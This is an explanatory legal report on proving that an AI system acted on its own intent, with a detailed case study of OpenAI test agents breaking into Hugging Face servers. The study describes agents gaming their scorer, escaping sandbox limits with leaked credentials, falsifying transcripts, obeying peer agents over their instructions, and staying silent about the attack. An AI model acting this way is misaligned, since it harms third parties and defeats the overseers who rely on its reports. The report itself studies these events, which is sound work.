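# Legal standards of proof for claims that an AI system acted on its own intent

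## What has to be proved, and how sure a court must be

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks in many steps. It can cause harm by deleting files, moving money or entering a computer network when no user or developer told it to. Investigators sometimes conclude that the system acted on its own intent. Anyone who wants a court or regulator to accept that conclusion must prove it. The standard of proof is how sure the court or regulator must be before treating a claim as fact.

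Courts have no special test for the intentions of machines. They use rules about states of mind that judges and legislators made for people and later extended to companies, along with rules about how much evidence is enough.

### The four levels of fault

*Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on crimes involving generative AI, explains that for most crimes the prosecution must prove both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. Lawyers call this state of mind mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind".

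American statutes used to describe mens rea with words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. In 1962 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, published the *Model Penal Code* as a draft for state legislatures to copy. It defined four terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* notes that they run from most to least blameworthy. The Code is not itself law, but many states have enacted its scheme or something close to it. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for example, nobody is guilty of murder, a felony or a misdemeanor without one of these four mental states.

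Suppose a man lights a bonfire and his neighbor's shed burns down. He acted purposely if burning the shed was his "conscious object", even if he burned it only as a means to another end, such as clearing his view. A conditional plan, such as burning the shed unless the neighbor moves it by noon, also counts as purpose.

If he only wanted to get rid of some leaves, but had piled them against the shed wall and was aware that the shed was practically certain to catch fire, he burned it knowingly. If the leaves were several yards away on a dry, windy day, and he saw sparks blowing toward the shed and carried on, he was reckless, because he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If he never thought about the sparks, though a reasonable person would have, he was negligent. For both recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct,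 so an ordinary lapse of attention might be enough for the neighbor to win damages but not for a conviction.

Proof of a higher level counts as proof of every lower one. Where a criminal statute names no level, the Code requires at least recklessness. A mistake is a defense if it rules out the required state of mind. For example, a man who destroys a shed he sincerely believes is his own does not have the purpose of destroying someone else's property. English law has no equivalent table, but its courts use similar ideas of intention, recklessness and negligence. An English jury may find intention where the defendant foresaw that a result was virtually certain.

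Strict liability requires no fault, so the state of mind of the man with the bonfire would be irrelevant under it. The Code calls this absolute liability and confines it mainly to minor violations and to statutes that plainly impose it. Strict liability plays a much larger part in civil law, where one party sues another for compensation, especially in claims over defective products. In much litigation about AI, therefore, the court never has to consider intent.

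### How courts find a state of mind

Courts have to infer intention from evidence. Judges in Massachusetts, following *Instruction 3.120 Intent* (2009), tell jurors that they cannot look directly into a person's mind and should examine the defendant's actions and words and the surrounding circumstances. Under New Jersey Courts' *State of Mind* (1993), the prosecution does not need a witness who heard the accused state a purpose. Inference from conduct can be enough, even for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In the bonfire case, a jury might hear about a quarrel over the shed, a can of gasoline bought that morning, and whether the man ran for the hose when the wall caught fire.

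Jurors in Massachusetts may infer that people ordinarily intend the natural and probable consequences of what they deliberately do, but the judge may not tell them to presume it. The US Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that such a presumption shifts the burden of proof onto the defendant. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2025), the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt each fact essential to a conclusion that rests on circumstantial evidence. If California jurors can reasonably conclude from that evidence either that the defendant had the required intent or that the defendant lacked it, they must conclude that the defendant lacked it.

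An Australian handbook for trial judges, from the Judicial Commission of NSW, gives the example of a person who deliberately hits another on the head with a hammer. A jury will have little trouble finding that the person intended serious injury, but the judge still reminds jurors to decide what this accused intended, not what they or a theoretical person would have intended. That warning matters more for an AI system, because jurors' lifelong experience of people helps them interpret a hammer blow but is a weaker guide to why a language model did something. Claims about an AI's intent will therefore usually need expert evidence, which must meet its own admissibility rules.

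### The standards of proof

American courts use three main standards of proof. *Addington v. Texas* (1979) concerned a man whom Texas wanted to commit to a mental hospital indefinitely. Chief Justice Burger explained in that case that a standard of proof conveys how confident society thinks the factfinder should be and divides the risk of a wrong decision between the two sides.

In an ordinary civil suit, the plaintiff must prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Society has little stake in which of two private parties wins a dispute over money, so the two share the risk of error about equally. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A wrongful conviction is so grave that society bears nearly all the risk of error and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

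Clear and convincing evidence lies between the two. Courts have required it for deportation, for revoking citizenship, and in some places for civil fraud claims, where a defendant could lose their reputation as well as money. Many states also require it for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The Supreme Court chose an intermediate standard of this kind in Addington. It thought a preponderance of the evidence was too weak a basis for locking someone up, but that the criminal standard might make it impossible to commit people who badly needed care.

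Whoever brings the case normally bears the burden of proof, except on certain defenses. Under the Model Penal Code, for example, a defendant who claims to have relied on an official but mistaken statement of the law must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence. It is uncertain how much the wording of the standards influences jurors. Burger conceded that no empirical studies were directly relevant, and suspected that people understand the middle standard least well of the three.

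English courts have only two standards. A civil claimant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities, which is the same test as preponderance. In criminal trials, judges now usually tell jurors that they must be sure of guilt, which is a plainer way to say "beyond reasonable doubt". In *Re B* (2008), the House of Lords confirmed that there is no intermediate standard for serious allegations in civil cases, though a judge may consider how inherently improbable an allegation is.

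All of these standards govern final findings. Much less is needed to start a case:

- A US federal agency may open an inquiry on mere suspicion, or simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950).
- A subpoena, an order to hand over documents or to testify, needs little more than relevance. A company that challenges a federal grand jury's subpoena as irrelevant has to show that there is no reasonable possibility of the material being relevant to the investigation.
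- A civil complaint in federal court must allege facts that would make the claim plausible if they were true.
- A grand jury may indict on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the accused committed the crime. In England, prosecutors must think a conviction more likely than not and must also consider a prosecution to be in the public interest.

A fire inspector can examine a burned shed just because there was a fire. Similarly, a state can demand an AI company's logs, or sue the company, long before anyone has proved what the system was trying to do. News that an AI company is under investigation, or even under indictment, is therefore poor evidence that an AI system intended anything.

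### AI systems are not legal persons

A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and duties and be sued. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) explains that the category includes human beings and entities such as companies. No major jurisdiction has recognized an AI system as a legal person. The Model Penal Code defines a "person" as a natural person or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, and an "act" as a bodily movement, so software meets neither definition.

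Legislators have mostly opposed recognizing AI as a legal person. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review. Tennessee's legislature passed a bill on AI personhood in spring 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). In September, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Representative Adrielle Camuel had proposed a law under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability. Rost criticizes laws against AI personhood because they don't provide for review as the science changes, but he acknowledges the concern behind them, that companies should not be able to shift liability onto their software.

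Law reformers in England and Wales are more open to the idea, but only for the future. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, raised AI personhood as a possible radical option in its discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the commission's concern about harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable". Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission did not think any existing system was clearly advanced enough to warrant personality.

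In 2026 Argentina's government proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run, but the legal person would be the corporation and not the AI. BusinessDay calls this distinction crucial for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. In August Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that such companies would need a human being or a legal entity to answer for them, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported. The wording was still under debate. In some US states an AI system can already lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, as Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent*, but again it is the company that can be sued.

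Legal persons that are not human have a long history and include Hindu idols, rivers and the Islamic endowments called waqfs. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, whose paper is excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that all of them have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act in practice but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is behind the act.

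It follows that no court can convict an AI system or order it to pay damages. Its intent can come up only as a fact in a case against someone else, usually the company that built it or the one that deployed it. An injured plaintiff might argue that a model had a standing tendency to break into other people's systems, and that this was a design defect, a flaw that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A company might argue that it was not at fault because nobody could have foreseen what the model did.

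The amount of proof needed depends on who is relying on the claim. The plaintiff in a civil suit must show that it is more likely than not that the tendency existed. A company on trial for a crime usually does not have to prove anything, and can be acquitted if its claim that it could not have foreseen what the AI system did leaves the jury with a reasonable doubt about the company's own state of mind.

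### What an own-intent claim contains

The statement that an AI "acted on its own intent" bundles together several assertions that call for different evidence. An own-intent claim, as the term is used from here on, has three parts:

1. Nobody instructed the harmful act.
2. The AI chose the act, either as a goal or as a means to one.
3. The goal was a lasting disposition that came from training, and not the product of an instruction or a mistake.

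If a company tells an agent to free up space on a server and the agent deletes another department's backups, the first part can be proved from records. These would show what the user typed, what standing instructions the company had given, and whether the agent had read a text in which an outsider had planted a command. Courts handle this sort of question every day.

On the second part, the rival explanation is that the agent made a mistake. It may have taken the backups for temporary files, much as the man with the bonfire may have taken the shed for his own. It would be evidence against a mistake if the agent had listed the files as backups before deleting them, or had bypassed a lock that protected them. Its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, might also contain a plan, although there is dispute about how far such text can be trusted.

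To prove the third part, someone would have to show that the same model tends to destroy protected data in other tasks and under other instructions, and that the tendency goes back to its training. Such a claim about a model's lasting disposition is closer to the question in Addington's case than to the usual question at a criminal trial. Burger contrasted the "specific, knowable facts" of a criminal charge with psychiatric diagnosis, which depends on how experts interpret behavior. He seriously doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. Researchers do have one advantage over psychiatrists, since they can run copies of a model through the same situation thousands of times.

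Courts can often stop after the second part. If someone pays an arsonist to burn the shed, the goal came from the customer, but the arsonist still burned it purposely. The jury doesn't need to know how the arsonist became someone who would take the job. Gervais and Nay make the corresponding point about machines in answer to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers have at most a derived intentionality, which they inherit from their designers. They reply that this makes little difference in law, which "has never required that intent be 'original'", and that companies and employees routinely act on goals that others gave them.

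Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users want, have a reason to go on to the third part. An agent that deleted backups because of one badly worded instruction may need only a better instruction. But if training made the model generally willing to destroy whatever stands in the way of a task, every copy of the model has that tendency, and it may show up in situations nobody has tested. Both cases can count as misalignment, which covers unwanted means as well as unwanted aims, but they need different fixes.

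When an expert reports that an agent deliberately broke a rule to complete its task, a lawyer may take this to mean the agent had intent, while a researcher understands only that the origin of the behavior is still unknown. That origin can matter in court, most of all in a product liability case, where the plaintiff has to trace the harm to the product and the defendant will want to blame the customer's instructions.

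Lawyers disagree about what to do with such a claim even if someone can prove it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that liability should not depend on an AI's intent, and that courts should hold the people and organizations behind it to objective standards such as reasonable care. The guide in Just Security rests on the more traditional view that most crimes require intent, and that the intent must be that of a person or company. Gervais and Nay argue that courts can treat an AI's own conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the AI a legal person, and attribute that conduct to the people or companies it acted for.

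## The Hugging Face break-in and what investigators found about the agents' motives

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI and outside researchers have since published extensive evidence about what the agents were trying to do, including excerpts from their chains of thought, so the case is a good test of a claim that an AI system acted on its own intent.

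### The test the agents were taking

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a piece of software with a specified vulnerability and had to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. The instructions allowed agents to use only that vulnerability and stated that an agent using any other approach would fail.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents could install software from an internal package server, and that server could reach the internet.

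About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the research model was trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things.

Warning signs had begun in May, when agents in training started leaving each other notes on the package server. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server the same way, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed the tests on July 7.

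### What happened between July 7 and July 13

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of July 8, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages on the rebuilt server and posted a request for help. Within three hours, more than 50 agents were writing to each other.

They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the hacking. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's automated scorer checked only the flags. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts, which recorded their reasoning and actions, and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They therefore put enormous effort into fooling this supposed check.

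Some of the agents thought that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs, which could show how the scoring worked. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. On July 11 agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. Hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to help. By July 13 they had run code on 41 production machines, collected credentials for other systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

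Early on July 12 a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, for reasons the outside investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents might be responsible until July 20, a day after it noticed agents breaking into its internal systems as well.

### Who investigated

Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the break-in in late July, with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also ran its own investigation with help from the security company CrowdStrike. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains the most detailed evidence on motive. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist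 at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises in July and August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files from the period. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

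### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. When it picked a single main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives are hard to tell apart.

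*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) emphasizes the search for answers more than the outside investigators do, calling attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident. But it also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had obtained the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. An agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it, so the outside investigators' reading seems better.

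On either reading, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. There is no sign that they wanted to hurt the company for its own sake. They resemble a man who burns down his neighbor's shed to clear his view. Under the Model Penal Code, he still burns it purposely.

The model also found that 66 of the 100 agents wanted credentials or infrastructure that the group could share, and that 21 wanted to help their peers. Some agents volunteered to gather information for the rest through experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. These volunteers may have been altruistic, but many believed that the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

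### Whether the agents knew it was off limits

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another acknowledged that it was going beyond the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness, but they found no agent that took the attack for an intended part of the test, which is strong evidence against an innocent mistake.

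A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others taking over Hugging Face's machines, called it "clearly unethical" and declined. Others went further before objecting. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The agent that vetoed it was apparently the same one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

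None of the agents reported the attack. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered alerting a human. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, others that they had no way to do it.

### What they tried to hide, and from whom

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts (at least 96), agents had falsified entries about what happened on the computer. All the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

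Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, they were targeting the automated scorer. They also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and even the clearest examples were weak. In one, an agent attached a bland, misleading description to a malicious change it submitted to Hugging Face's code. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

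When a person destroys evidence, a jury may infer that they knew they had done wrong. The agents' tampering supports the narrower inference that they expected the scorer to reject what they had done. They discussed the cheating openly in their chains of thought, which they made no apparent effort to disguise. Still, they were learning to falsify the same transcripts that human investigators would later rely on.

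### Three facts that complicate the motive

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are, unintentionally, impossible to break into by the permitted route. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This explains why the agents started looking for another way, but it only partly excuses them, because they could have left those tasks unsolved. OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely or saying that a task is broken.

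Agents may also have mistaken each other's requests for instructions. In the sample of 100, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because of a division of labor. OpenAI describes an agent that had reasoned it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and went ahead.

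Training may have made that mistake more likely. An OpenAI researcher told the outside investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication resulted from training in which models worked together through an official tool. An agent that attacked Hugging Face because it had learned to accept work from other agents may have chosen the attack in a weaker sense than one that thought of it unprompted.

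### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the period that the outside investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the data came from July 7 or later. The seven agreed questions did not cover whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR had called in late July for investigations of that last kind, into the "motives" behind such incidents and their origins in training and deployment.

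OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The three investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which was more than they could read. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident that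 they would have noticed.

Most important for the question of intent, the investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore could not rerun copies of it with one detail changed, such as by giving it solvable tasks or hiding the message board, to see whether it still attacked.

### The dispute over independence

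Several members of Congress have criticized OpenAI's handling of the evidence. In a September 9 letter to the company that cited The New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and provided data on only one week. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the outside investigation incomplete and limited in scope, and reported Senator Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its report. When Representative Casar asked for the agents' logs, OpenAI instead referred him to the outside investigation and other published material. The Office of Representative Casar called that response insufficient.

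Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged in their report that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions and described OpenAI as very forthcoming. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice when they said their data were incomplete.

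Before those return visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covered over 90%, and the investigators discovered only at that stage that agents had successfully falsified records. The episode supports both sides, because OpenAI did supply what was missing, but a report based on its first selection would have omitted one of the most important facts.

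The terms of access weaken any explanation of why the incident happened more than they weaken the account of what happened that week. OpenAI's admissions that it missed early warnings are also fairly credible, since they could be used against it. Its explanations of the model's behavior deserve more caution, because it has an interest in presenting the incident as a freak event that its commercial products would not repeat.

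### How far the record supports an own-intent claim

There is strong evidence that no person told the agents to carry out the attack. Their instructions ruled out any route other than the specified vulnerability, and OpenAI refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Requests from other agents make it harder to determine why many individual agents took part, but they cannot explain how the attack began. The agent that created the message board seems to have started the search for Hugging Face credentials, following up an idea of its own.

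There is also strong evidence that agents chose the attack as a means to an end. They discussed what they hoped to gain, recognized that the attack was out of scope, and kept going for days despite obstacles. This conclusion would hold even if the AI model had mislabeled many of the motives, but it is less certain for any particular agent, especially one that joined late because another agent had given it a job.

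The evidence that the attack came from a lasting disposition is much weaker, and nearly all of it comes from OpenAI. The company reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common as training went on. In OpenAI's example, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Serious cases of unauthorized communication also rose sharply during training.

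OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model was given the standing instructions and software setup of OpenAI's commercial products. Its public summary did not name the model tested. The result counts against the idea that the model was bent on breaking into other people's systems whatever its instructions, though a tendency that depends on circumstances can still be real. The record supports, with moderate confidence, the conclusion that training left the model inclined to go out of bounds when it was stuck on a task and had little guidance about where to stop.

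## The view that liability should not depend on the AI's intent

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could establish what the agents did far better than why they were inclined to do it. Ayres and Balkin, who teach at Yale Law School, argue that a court should not have to find out why an AI system acted as it did. They think the people and companies behind a system should be liable for the risks it creates for others, whatever the system was trying to do.

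### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules make liability depend on a state of mind. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI agents lack human-like intentions, though they leave open whether later ones might have them. If no person intended the harm either, such a rule can leave the victim with nobody to sue. A company could also lower its legal exposure by giving a job to software instead of an employee. Ayres and Balkin think that replacing a human agent with an artificial one should not reduce the duty of care.

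Courts already have two ways to assess conduct when they cannot tell what an actor intended or when the actor has no mind. One is to ascribe an intention. In tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breach of contract, a person who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as having intended it. The other is to compare the conduct with an outside standard. A driver who sincerely thought 60 miles an hour was safe in fog is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down.

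Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. Fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests first, already owe more than reasonable care. A company that used AI for a fiduciary's work would owe the same higher duty.

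Their main example is defamation. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove actual malice, which, despite its name, means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a politician's crimes, and the model makes up a list. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with actual malice. Its developer may never have thought about the politician. Applied literally, the rule would leave the politician without a remedy, however much damage the list did.

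Courts demand proof of a guilty state of mind in such cases because people who fear lawsuits may keep quiet even when they have something true and useful to say. The Supreme Court gave the same reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), when it required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making threats had some awareness of how others would take them. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and will not keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. Listeners have an interest in hearing what a program produces, but courts do not excuse a malicious human speaker on that ground either.

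They conclude that a court should compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a reckless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for false accusations, filter them out, fix new problems as they appeared and warn users. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would be responsible for its own part. If someone prompted the model for damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, and published them, that person would still be liable under the ordinary rule, because that person has intentions.

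A lawsuit that Ayres and Balkin mention has since ended, and the outcome partly supports their view. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI. It found no actual malice because knowing that a model sometimes makes mistakes does not amount to knowing that a particular statement is probably false. Walters also lost on negligence, partly because he had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. A claimant under an objective standard does not have to prove a state of mind, but must still prove a lack of care.

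Gervais and Nay criticize Ayres and Balkin's position as "metaphysical denial" because it infers from AI's lack of mental states that a human must always be responsible. The criticism is only partly fair. Their factual claim that AI lacks mental states looks weaker now that agents have written out plans, recognized that these were out of bounds, and carried them out. But Ayres and Balkin's argument about the purpose of the rules does not depend on that claim. Even if an agent had intentions in every sense, it would have no money to pay damages, and the company that built it would still be the one able to make it safer.

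### What a claimant proves in a negligence case

Suppose a hosting company tells an AI agent to free up space on its servers, and the agent deletes a customer's only backups. The customer sues both the hosting company and the agent's developer for negligence. The customer must prove by a preponderance of the evidence a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link between the breach and the loss, and the loss itself.

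A duty usually exists where someone's activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm to others. The hosting company also has a duty to its customer, which may come mainly from their contract. Breach means failing to take the precautions a reasonable company would have taken. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In its modern form, a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of an accident, and L is the size of the loss.

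For example, a developer might be able to cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1% by spending $1 million a year on better containment. The precaution would save an average of $2 million a year (2% of $100 million), twice what it costs, so leaving it out would be a breach. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but the customer could make the same kind of argument for requiring the agent to ask before deleting anything.

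The customer must then show that the precaution would have prevented the loss. If the hosting company's staff approved every deletion request without reading it, a confirmation step might have changed nothing. The harm must also have been a foreseeable result of the breach. The customer normally has to show only that a reasonable company would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not that anyone predicted the exact commands the agent would use. Earlier incidents and the developer's own safety tests are obvious evidence of foreseeability.

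None of this requires a finding about why the agent deleted the backups. A company could be negligent if it kept running agents after its staff had seen them break out of their test environment, whether the agents were scheming or confused.

Negligence law has a significant gap, however. American courts usually refuse damages for purely financial losses between strangers, with no injury to a person or property. They also disagree about whether lost or corrupted data count as property damage. Much of the harm software agents do is lost data, lost business and the cost of investigating an intrusion.

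### What a claimant proves about a defective design

In a product liability case, the claimant can focus on the product instead of how carefully the company behaved. The claimant must show that the product had a defect when it left the seller and that this defect caused the harm. A design defect affects every copy of the product, unlike a manufacturing defect such as a crack in one bottle.

American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well where everyday experience is a good guide, as with a car that catches fire while parked. It's harder to apply to an AI agent, because ordinary users have no settled idea of how safe an agent with access to their files ought to be. They would probably expect it not to destroy files it had no permission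 to touch, but they may have no expectation about how it should behave among hundreds of other agents.

Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger without making the product too expensive or much less useful. For the deleted backups, an expert might propose an agent that moved files to a folder from which they could be recovered for 30 days. An agent that could never delete anything would be even safer, but it could not free up space.

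The rules and the burden of proof vary by state. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant may use either test, and once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectation test and declined to require proof of an alternative design.

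Ayres and Balkin call the risk-utility test the best analogy for designing or training a risky AI program. The test suits AI well in one respect, because researchers can run the original program and the proposed alternative through the same task thousands of times and count the failures. A claimant would want evidence like OpenAI's finding that standing instructions and a different software setup could cut attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold.

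### Whether software is a product

A claimant can use these tests only if the AI system counts as a product. Gervais and Nay explain that courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so claimants had to prove negligence tied to a specific human error. Recent courts have kept that approach but increasingly treat it as incomplete.

The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in federal court in Orlando. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to AI characters on the company's app, Character.AI. The company argued that the app was a service and that what its characters said was protected speech.

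Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words and images as products, and that they have rejected product claims against the makers of video games that allegedly inspired violence. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a person hit by a driver claimed that the app's design was distracting. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from the ideas or expressions in it.

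Garcia's complaint objected both to the app's content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and to its design. It alleged that the app imitated human mannerisms, did not confirm users' ages and gave users no way to exclude indecent material. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control, which was enough to allege a duty of care. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech.

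The ruling is important, but other courts do not have to follow it. At that stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true, so Garcia had not yet proved any defect. Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence.

An agent that deletes files or breaks into a network should be easier than a chatbot to treat as a product, because the harm comes from what the software does and not from the ideas it expresses. But American product liability covers companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Negligence would be the more natural claim in that case.

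### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

The law professor Gabriel Weil would go further than Ayres and Balkin. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that negligence law is too weak for the most advanced systems. A claimant must show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. If nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue their developers' intended aims, there may be no such precaution, and the victims of a careful developer would bear the loss. Courts in negligence cases also rarely ask whether the developer should have built the system at all.

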